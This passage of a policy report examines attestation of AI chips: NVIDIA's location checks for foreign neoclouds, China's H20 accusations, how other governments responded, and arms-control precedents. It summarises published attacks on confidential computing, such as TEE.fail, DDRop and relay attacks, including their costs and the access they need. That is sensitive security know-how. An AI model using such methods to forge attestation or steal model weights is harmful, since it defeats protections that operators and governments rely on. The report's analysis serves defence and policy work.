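NVIDIA's announcement does not define "neocloud". Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain fit the usual description, and parts of Mistral's, Deutsche Telekom's and G42's businesses might too. A ministry that buys servers for its own use is probably not a neocloud, but one that rents GPUs from a domestic neocloud would be using chips that report to NVIDIA. Sovereign AI projects often depend on neoclouds because few governments want to build large GPU clusters themselves.

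Foreign operators have said little in public about the requirement. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) reported that NVIDIA was imposing traceability on foreign neoclouds. One of the few companies to comment was International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional base in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, its vice-president of global sales, told Martin that the new licence rule added a new layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he was happy to promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

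Other companies may well reason the same way. The software is free, and a neocloud that cannot get GPUs has no business. Few of these companies could risk offending the company that allocates scarce chips, so their silence is weak evidence that they find the monitoring acceptable.

European operators may also have trouble complying with the data rules discussed earlier. If a neocloud's figures on GPU use reveal what a public customer is doing, sending those figures to a portal outside the EU could conflict with the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act's rules on telemetry. NVIDIA could avoid the problem by hosting the portal in the EU or by requiring only chip identities and approximate locations. France's SecNumCloud standard raises a similar question.

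### Does attestation still serve the customer?

Attestation still gives a neocloud's customers its original protection. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine can withhold its decryption key until the machine passes attestation. No feature that NVIDIA describes in Fleet Intelligence would let the company read the hospital's records or the model's weights.

Location evidence could even help such customers. A German authority whose contract requires processing in the EU usually has to rely on the provider's word that this happens. A signed and timed reply from a landmark server in Frankfurt would be better evidence. But the customer would need to see the result, and so far NVIDIA has offered such results to operators for American audits, not to their customers.

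Requiring neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence largely removes a privacy benefit of NVIDIA's on-premises cache. The cache lets an operator attest its GPUs without routinely revealing their number or location, but Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA that information anyway.

It also changes who relies on the signature. In an export audit, as in the Gulf deals, the US government relies on the evidence, and the customer is under suspicion. Operators could decline Fleet Intelligence when it was an optional maintenance tool. Now that they must accept it to do business, it is harder to describe as a service to them, even if they still find the dashboard useful.

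According to the same announcement, NVIDIA is creating a national security team that will deal with the American intelligence community, under a vice-president who reports to the chief executive. This gives foreign governments another reason for caution, because they have to judge how NVIDIA would respond to a secret request from the US government, and closer contact with the intelligence agencies makes it somewhat harder to assume the company would act independently. The team is not evidence that NVIDIA would certify a false GPU, and the company has good reason to want advice on smuggling and espionage.

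CSET's proposal for an independent operator would ease part of this problem. If a third party ran the landmarks and stored the results, NVIDIA would still certify the chips but would not need to know where each one was. The operator could report a chip to BIS only when the chip appeared to be outside its approved country. A European government would presumably be more comfortable with a European operator, but CSET's proposal would require BIS to certify that operator.

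## How have China and other governments responded?

China has publicly accused NVIDIA of selling an AI chip with a backdoor and has been removing American processors from government computers. It has also begun to let Chinese companies buy limited numbers of NVIDIA's GPUs, because its own chipmakers cannot yet meet demand. Other governments that buy American chips have argued mainly about licences, the location of data and the nationality of cloud operators, and few have publicly asked who signs the hardware's attestations.

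### The H20 summons

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a weaker GPU NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator was concerned that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025).

The CAC, as quoted by TRT World, said that serious security problems with NVIDIA's chips had recently come to light and that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It added that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The CAC required NVIDIA to explain itself and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace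 watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It thus asked the company to disprove an accusation without publishing a firmware sample, test result or description of a mechanism to support it.

Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to Bill Foster's May 2025 chip-tracking proposal and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before. The unnamed experts may be those who told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking.

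If so, they supported a narrower claim than the CAC's. A signed reply can help locate a chip, but an H20 on an isolated network never sends one. The CAC's case for remote shutdown was weaker still, because NVIDIA can withhold attestation collateral, but a Chinese company running its own model in its own building could ignore that.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". David Reber, its chief security officer, then expanded on this in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a hidden off switch would endanger far more than AI, because medical scanners and air traffic radar systems also use the company's GPUs. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* notes that he also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted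 in 1993, with a copy of each chip's key held for the authorities. A researcher found a flaw in its design the next year, and few people bought it.

Reber's denial is categorical, but outsiders cannot check it because the GPU's firmware is secret. The denial also does not address NVIDIA's control of the root of trust. NVIDIA documents that it signs firmware and can revoke certificates, and neither is a backdoor in Reber's sense. Even if the denial is accurate for the chips NVIDIA sells today, it would do little to reassure a government that fears what the company might sign in future.

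A later decision by NVIDIA weakened part of Reber's argument. He had dismissed comparisons with services that find a lost phone because those are optional and under the user's control. Sixteen months later, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. Operators install that software knowingly and it cannot switch off a GPU, so it does not support the CAC's allegations about the H20. But the CAC was right to expect that American pressure for tracking would reach NVIDIA's foreign customers.

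### From discouragement to rationing

Chinese officials gave most of their later guidance in private, so the details come from press reports.

| Date | Chip | What Chinese authorities reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H20 | Pressed companies to justify orders and to avoid the chip in government work |
| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D | Told large companies to stop testing and ordering it |
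| November 2025 | All foreign AI chips | Required data centres built with state money to use Chinese ones |
| Early 2026 | H200 | Held up purchases that Washington had approved |
| July 2026 | H200 | Told selected companies that they could buy limited numbers |
| August 2026 | H200 | Let small batches into the mainland |
| September 2026 | RTX Pro 5500 | Asked companies how many they planned to buy |

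The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. President Trump cleared its sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, in return for 25 per cent of each sale, and by May the US government had licensed about ten companies. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then had to approve every purchase and let almost nothing through.

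China relented in July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Companies could use the H200s only to train models and would have to run finished models on Chinese chips, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*.

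ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run that many.

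The most recent signs point to more buying. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a new workstation chip. *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (The News International, 2026) took the request as a signal that the ministry might permit the purchases. By October 20, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards for about $35 billion, according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). NVIDIA may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, which would still be at least 150,000 cards.

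### Security, industrial policy and bargaining

The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials justified limiting American chips by citing a cybersecurity risk and the fear that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry. Critics say the cybersecurity accusations may also have been a bargaining tool. These explanations predict somewhat different behaviour, so the record gives some help in telling them apart.

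The best evidence of a real security concern is a set of purchasing guidelines for ordinary processors that China issued in December 2023, before the H20 dispute. They steer government bodies towards "safe and reliable" processors. The approved list had 18 at the time, all Chinese, with none from Intel or AMD. This is a more direct rejection of an American root of trust than anything the CAC said about GPUs, because a GPU's protection in a confidential server depends on the processor's. It also fits what a cautious government would do, which is to protect its own offices before a video app. However, the guidelines also gave Chinese processor makers a captive market.

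Industrial policy explains the treatment of commercial companies better than security concerns do. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that buyers of the H200 must explain why they need it rather than a Chinese alternative. A regulator worried mainly about backdoors would ask how a company planned to isolate the chips or what firmware they ran. Moving a suspect chip to Hong Kong also does little to keep a model trained on it secret, but it does reserve mainland demand for domestic suppliers, which the Financial Times gave as the purpose. Analysts cited by Feng see the limited purchases as a way to ease a shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Some companies had already been moving their spending to those chipmakers, according to *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026).

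The rule on training and finished models fits either motive. A model in use handles customers' data every day and has to stay available, so a government that feared spying or shutdown would want Chinese chips for that work first. But running finished models is also what Chinese chips do best, so a government that only wanted to help Huawei would make the same rule.

The evidence for bargaining is mostly timing. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the CAC summoned NVIDIA days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20. The CAC had also acted against an American chipmaker without showing its evidence in 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips over security problems it did not describe. But the timing also fits an honest review, because a regulator had little reason to investigate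 the H20 while the United States was blocking its sale.

The evidence suggests that security concerns motivate China's policy for government systems, while its policy for commercial systems is mainly industrial. It doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, and the later purchases suggest that Chinese officials did not consider NVIDIA's GPUs too dangerous for the country's leading AI companies.

Those purchases do not show trust in NVIDIA's signature, because a company that owns its GPUs and guards the building can run them without requesting an attestation report. If ByteDance wants confidential computing, it can use processors from Chinese companies such as Hygon, with Chinese signing keys. China can therefore buy American computing power without relying on American attestation, but a customer renting a server in someone else's data centre does not have that choice.

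### Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea

These five governments are on better terms with Washington and have welcomed American chips into national computing programmes. The table lists the rules that come closest to covering the hardware, and the chips or computing that each government pays for.

| Government | What it asks or advises | What it funds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The privacy regulator's guidance covers TEEs and warns of side-channel attacks | Up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British companies |
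| Canada | A white paper on public cloud treats foreign law as a limit on sovereignty over data | About C$2 billion for computing in Canada |
| India | Makers of internet-connected security cameras must submit source code and hardware for testing | Subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs and AI chips |
| Japan | Operators of critical infrastructure must report important equipment to the government before installing it | Fujitsu's server processor and the chip manufacturer Rapidus |
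| South Korea | Clouds for public bodies need a national security certificate, with Korean-approved encryption | Domestic AI chip designers, as well as a large purchase from NVIDIA |

India's camera rule, in force since April 2025, is the most intrusive of these. It gives government laboratories the kind of access that Britain's Huawei centre had, and officials introduced it largely out of concern about Chinese equipment. The rule does not cover GPUs, and India has less leverage over NVIDIA than over camera makers, which it can replace more easily.

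Japan has gone furthest towards a different root of trust. With government support, Fujitsu has been developing MONAKA, a server processor based on designs from the British company Arm, with built-in confidential computing and a planned launch in 2027. If Fujitsu holds the signing keys, a Japanese ministry could attest a virtual machine without relying on AMD or Intel. But Japan plans to combine a successor to MONAKA with NVIDIA's GPUs in its next national supercomputer. An AI workload there would still depend on NVIDIA's root to attest the GPUs, which do most of the computation.

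South Korea regulates cloud services more strictly than the processors they run on. American cloud companies long complained that its certification rules kept them out of the public sector, and the US government raised the issue in trade talks. South Korea relaxed the rules for less sensitive systems in 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since qualified at the lowest certification level. In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs, including up to 50,000 for government-led projects. The government also supports Korean chip designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, whose products could eventually replace some of NVIDIA's.

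Canada's white paper acknowledges that the country does not have full sovereignty over data held by a cloud provider that is subject to another country's law. Canada's sovereign computing programme mainly funds domestic data centres. Its first large award, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI company Cohere, which arranged to use a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American neocloud. The public money therefore paid for computing in Canada with an American operator and American chips, the combination in which attestation protects a customer least against the US government.

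Britain has promised to spend £100 million as the first customer for British AI chips that reach an agreed standard. That is small compared with the cost of a large GPU cluster, but a purchase commitment could help a new supplier more than a research grant would. The commitment would give Britain its own root of trust only if the supplier can build attestation into the chip and keep the keys in Britain.

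### How the licensing rule went down in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a new licence requirement for advanced AI chips and designated Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that President Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping at the time.

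The licence requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, but it exempts American companies that run data centres there, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). A Malaysian ministry that wants AI computing quickly therefore has a reason to rent it from an American cloud company rather than a local one. If it does, the US government will have authority over both the operator and the chipmaker. When the US eased its restrictions for the UAE, it similarly gave American companies open-ended access but set a deadline for G42.

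NVIDIA also imposed its own restrictions. Before the rule, it had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). Ten days after the announcement, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (The National, 2026) reported that the company had stopped deliveries to South-East Asia.

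#### Malaysia

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries, as it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects. Two days after the announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He called the chips strategic assets and thought the rules would give investors clear direction, but he also wanted clarification on licensing and on services to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) carried a similar call for guidance and support for companies.

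However, Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence for the accusation behind the rule, that data centre tenants there had re-exported chips illegally, and he asked for the shipping manifests. On December 1 he also asked the United States for a list of companies that import NVIDIA's AI chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

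The day before, NVIDIA had announced its location-checking requirement for foreign neoclouds. Once the requirement takes effect, NVIDIA will probably know more about the GPUs in Malaysia than Malaysian customs does. Its location records could supply some of the evidence Johari wants, but NVIDIA has said nothing about sharing them with host governments.

Malaysia has acted on American information when it has had any. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliated companies, Malaysia ordered its data centres not to host them, lease capacity to them or do business with them. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States, but refuses any condition that would stop Chinese or other companies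 from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

Malaysia's experience in May 2025 shows how narrow the choice is. A deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, which would have given the country a Chinese root of trust. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. BIS had warned that same month that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules.

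#### Singapore and Brazil

Singapore's ministries for digital development and trade issued a joint statement, quoted by AsiaOne, the morning after the announcement. They said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies and did not condone firms that used a link with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. They did not contest the American description of Singapore as a diversion risk. "Trusted" here means that the US trusts the buyer, as in the Gulf deals.

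The government knows the underlying technology, since its programme to test privacy technologies with companies, begun in 2022, includes TEEs. It thus encourages companies to rely on attestation for their data while it negotiates for the chips that produce that attestation, and it treats the two as separate subjects.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objected that the rule grouped Brazil with four Asian hubs without explaining why. It gave as the most likely explanation a large data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, the video app founded by China's ByteDance. If that is right, one foreign tenant has made it harder for every Brazilian buyer, including the state, to get advanced chips. Brazil's government cloud already shows a preference for local control, since the state-owned companies Serpro and Dataprev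 run it in their own data centres, partly with technology from American cloud companies.

### Who asks about the hardware root

Singapore's joint statement and the reported remarks of Malaysia's two leaders cover licences, customers, smuggling and investment, but not attestation, firmware or signing keys. The main Gulf announcements don't mention these either, and the European Commission's cloud bill excludes hardware. China's list of approved processors and its complaint about the H20 are the clearest official challenges to attestation rooted in American chips among the measures described here.

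A government's silence about attestation rooted in American chips is weak evidence of acceptance. Its intelligence agencies may have assessed the chips in secret, and a government waiting for an export licence has little to gain by questioning the supplier in public. Many officials also buy AI as a hosted service, so they negotiate over data and uptime and never see an attestation report.

Governments have been most demanding where they had another supplier. China could exclude Intel and AMD processors from government offices because it had Chinese replacements, and it relaxed its limits on foreign GPUs when domestic ones ran short. Malaysia had a Chinese alternative but gave it up within a day. Britain and India obtained source code from makers of telecoms equipment and cameras whose products they could replace, but neither has publicly demanded it from NVIDIA.

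## Does attestation still prove anything when a foreign state holds the machine?

Attestation proves much less to a distant verifier when a hostile state holds the machine, because the state may be able to extract the machine's signing key. With a copy of that key, it could sign a report for any computer running any software, and the verifier would accept the report even though the vendor had done nothing wrong. The verifier then needs some other reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine.

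### Attacks on memory and on the host

A TEE encrypts memory that sits in modules outside the processor. Intel's early SGX for personal computers protected at most 512 MB of it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that server versions can protect 1 TB, but that Intel weakened the encryption to make this possible. The processor can no longer detect when someone replaces current data with an older copy. Identical data also produces identical encrypted data, so anyone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values.

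Researchers have exploited such weaknesses since December 2024. Two of the attacks below, Fabricked and Mior, need only control of the server's software. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Products | Access | Equipment | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Physical, or administrator rights with some memory modules | Under $10 | False attestation reports | Firmware fixes |
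| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | A server's attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | About $50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the host | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; secrets from AMD machines | Out of scope |
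| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on four EPYC series | Control of the host | None | False attestation reports | Firmware fixes |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the host | $159 in parts | False Intel TDX reports | Intel and AMD had advance notice |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | False attestation reports | Some fixes out, others due in December |

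AMD was able to fix BadRAM, which AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated as medium severity. But the fix did not last long as a general defence, because a later attack, Battering RAM, works despite it, using a module that cost KU Leuven's researchers less than 50 euros.

WireTap and TEE.fail did more damage to attestation because they extracted signing keys. WireTap took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took a key from a fully updated Intel server in good standing and used it to sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a key from a program in a protected virtual machine. That exposes the program's secrets but does not by itself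 let anyone forge AMD's reports.

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The drop to under $1,000 matters for criminals and hobbyists, but a government could afford either. A government cares more about how long an attack takes and whether anyone notices. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) improved both with a small device that a person can install in minutes and then operate entirely through software. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to spot, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

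Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors, so servers with those processors will remain exposed for as long as their owners keep them. AMD has made one exception, issuing fixes for another physical attack as an extra precaution, which it lists in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

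Fabricked is more worrying for an ordinary cloud customer because the operator can carry it out without touching the server. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as any cloud operator does. The attack misleads the chip's security processor during start-up, which then lets the attacker forge attestation reports. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and released fixes for its main server processors that November and December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require. For the EPYC 9005 series, which includes the processors in the Dell server described earlier, that is version 5 of the SEV-SNP firmware.

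Requiring a minimum version works only while the secrets behind AMD's version-specific signing keys are safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind those keys from AMD's older Milan processors. Anyone with that secret should be able to derive the key for a patched version and use it to sign a report from an unpatched machine.

The fixes also keep needing replacement. *Mior* (2026) forged AMD's reports again using a different method. The Hacker News reported on November 13 that one part of AMD's fix was dated August 12, but that AMD would not give server makers the platform firmware until December, so many servers are probably still exposed.

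According to The Hacker News (2025), there is no public evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, since a victim would have received a valid attestation report.

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

An attacker can also redirect the customer's connection without tampering with the server. On the web, a server proves its identity with a certificate when it sets up a secure (TLS) connection. Some confidential computing systems send an attestation report in place of the certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two such designs, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, and found that an attacker could divert the connection to a different server. Unless the report contains a unique hardware identifier, the customer can't tell which server sent it, so a compromised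 machine anywhere in the world could take the place of the right one.

Press accounts such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) combined this with a second finding, the *relay attack*, which a draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, treats separately. In a relay attack, the customer checks a real report from the legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were both vulnerable. Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026) add in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that attackers can exploit the flaw without physical access.

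These findings apply to systems that attest while the connection is opening. To divert a connection, an attacker must get between the customer and the server and have a compromised machine whose attestation report the customer will accept. Physical attacks make such machines easier to obtain.

IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) proposes keeping ordinary server authentication alongside attestation and tying each attestation report to both the connection and an identifier for the machine. Vendors have begun to respond. According to IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), the proposed standard's editors withdrew it on July 23, 2026, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory six days later. Standards work is also moving towards attestation after the connection is open, according to *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* on Google Cloud's community site.

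In the IETF proposal, the infrastructure provider assigns the machine's identifier. This should work well against an intruder on the network, but a customer who suspects the provider would need its own list of the chips it expects to use.

### A European customer of an American-run cloud

The US government could obtain a false report from an American-run cloud without the chipmaker's help, because the operator already has the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by the authorities as one way someone could install their device. An order for such access might also be easier to get than one forcing a chipmaker to sign something false, since American law already requires cloud companies to hand over data they control.

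Physical attacks weaken the case for putting a European processor in an American-run cloud. If the US government could extract the key from a server in the operator's building, it would not need the European signer's help. The European chip would help only if it resisted physical attacks better than Intel's and AMD's chips do.

An attacker may also be able to use a key from a different server than the customer's. Any government can buy an Intel server, extract its key at home, and use the key against customers whose verifiers accept every genuine Intel chip. It would still have to redirect their connections or recruit someone at the operator. Russia and China could do this too, so even a customer who trusts Washington has reason to check which chip signed a report.

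A ministry that guards its own servers and accepts attestation reports only from them is well protected against both methods. ANSSI published its advice to customers who fear their provider eleven days before Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail, and the attacks since then have strengthened the case for it.

### An American laboratory's model in a Gulf data centre

When an American laboratory puts a model in Abu Dhabi, the laboratory relies on the attestation while the host state controls the territory. Model weights are especially hard to protect there because they stay valuable for months and the laboratory cannot cancel a stolen copy. A single false attestation report would be enough to lose them if the laboratory accepted it and released the decryption key.

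The laboratory can refuse reports from chips it has not registered at the site. But a host with access to the racks could extract a key from one of the registered servers. The laboratory also has to confirm that the GPUs' reports come from the same machine as the processor's, or it could accept a borrowed NVIDIA report like the one Chuang and colleagues used.

The laboratory's safety therefore depends heavily on who works in the building. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, so they should be able to control who gets near the servers from day to day. If a laboratory put its weights in an Emirati ministry's data centre, the ministry's technicians would have the access that the physical attacks require.

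The UAE has a strong reason not to steal a model, because doing so would put its supply of American chips at risk. A technician secretly working for China would not share that concern. To use DDRop, the technician would need a few minutes at the server and an accomplice who controlled its software.

### A regulator checking chips in a rival's territory

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of their AI training runs, and each used attestation to show the other what its chips were doing. Each government would own the servers it was reporting on. It could practise extracting keys from spare machines for months, use a state laboratory, and order its operators to cooperate. A list of registered chips would add little, because the government could extract the keys from those chips too. A valid report would then be only slightly better evidence than a signed letter from the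 government.

Attestation could not replace inspectors, but it would still help catch accidental violations and give them a detailed statement to compare with what they find on site.

Checks on a chip's location are more secure for now. Faking a GPU's location requires a copy of its signing key, and none of the researchers behind these attacks extracted one. They took keys from CPUs, and Chuang and colleagues borrowed a real GPU's report because that was enough for their purpose. A regulator shouldn't rely on this for long, since a state that learned to extract a GPU's key would have good reason to keep it secret.

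### What revocation, seals, guards and inspections restore

Revocation restores trust only after somebody discovers that a key was stolen, which is difficult. In one DDRop experiment, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored its original data, so its later reports looked normal. Revocation is also very expensive when a flaw affects a whole generation of hardware. If Intel revoked every processor exposed to TEE.fail, its customers would have to replace most of their confidential servers or do without attestation.

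Since TEE.fail, some cryptocurrency networks have begun to accept only processors in known, physically secure places. Keeping a list of these processors takes little work, but somebody has to vouch that each place is secure. A cloud company can do this for customers worried about break-ins, but its assurance is worth much less to those worried about the company itself.

Tamper-evident housing shows that somebody has opened a server, and some housings also erase the keys inside. Hardware security modules have been sold with such protection for decades. AI servers are harder to seal because they use several kilowatts each, need constant cooling, and break down often. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware problems. If a quarter of those had required a technician to open a sealed server, an inspector would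 have had to replace about two seals a day.

Chipmakers could build some of the protection into the chip. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is shielding the back of the silicon, apparently in its Versal chips for specialised equipment rather than its EPYC server processors. Even in server processors, this shielding would not prevent attacks on memory modules outside the chip.

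Guards cost little compared with a large cluster. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, ten posts would cost $7.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $1 billion that Humain's first approved chips were worth. A ministry with only a few servers could save money by putting them in a locked cage in a building that already has guards.

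But the guards have to work for the party that relies on the reports. An American laboratory can require this in its contract with a Gulf host. A European customer would have trouble getting its own guards into an American cloud company's data centre, and China is very unlikely to accept American guards at its computing sites.

Inspections are easier to accept because the inspectors leave. They can look for added devices and compare memory modules with known good ones, because somebody could swap in a modified module before the server is delivered. The owner has to take servers out of service for this and let foreigners see how the site is built. If the inspectors find a tampered server, they have to doubt every report it has signed since their last visit.

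## What does arms control show about equipment that rivals must both trust?

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can design and test a measuring device together, but that it takes years. The United States and Russia worked on one for more than a decade, and Britain and Norway built another. Both devices were far simpler than an AI chip, but neither entered routine treaty use.

### What each side fears

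Suppose two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. One state, the host, presents a sealed container and declares that there is a warhead inside. The other sends inspectors with a radiation detector. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the detector's readings could support the declaration, but they would also reveal details of the warhead's design.

An *information barrier* is a system that takes the secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a yes or no, usually as a green or red light. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that both sides must trust it at the same time but have different concerns. The host fears that it will leak secrets, deliberately or through a fault. The inspectors fear a hidden switch that lets the host choose the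 result. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Glaser's warning that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make one that "always gives you a green light".

Specialists call the host's check for leaks *certification* and the inspectors' check for cheating *authentication*. Each side wants to examine the device last and in private, because whoever does so could tamper with it. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, presented the same two concerns to a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms control specialists in Beijing, so specialists in the two countries that matter most for AI already know about the problem.

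### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. Its purpose, according to IAEA (2001), was to develop a way for the agency to verify weapons material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the device that experts from all three parties specified. It would check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the amount of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold.

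The device had two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode, they saw only the lights. The computers had no hard drives, and their programs were stored in read-only memory. Secret readings stayed in memory that loses its contents without power, and a separate circuit cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure in secure mode.

Good results in open mode are reassuring only if the device works the same way in secure mode. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain that the final version addressed this by using one computer to take the measurements and another to handle the door switches, the type of container and the display. Data could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer received no signal about whether an item was secret. That made it harder to cheat only on secret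 items, though a hidden program might still have recognised the test samples by their radiation.

The initiative ended in 2002, but American and Russian laboratories continued the work under contract. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the device and demonstrated it in June 2009. The American observers never entered the demonstration room. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, they followed by telephone from a conference room and watched a video of each morning's work in the afternoon. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera and chose one of the samples. The baggage tag worked like a nonce in attestation: it proved that the recording was recent, but not that the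 device could be trusted.

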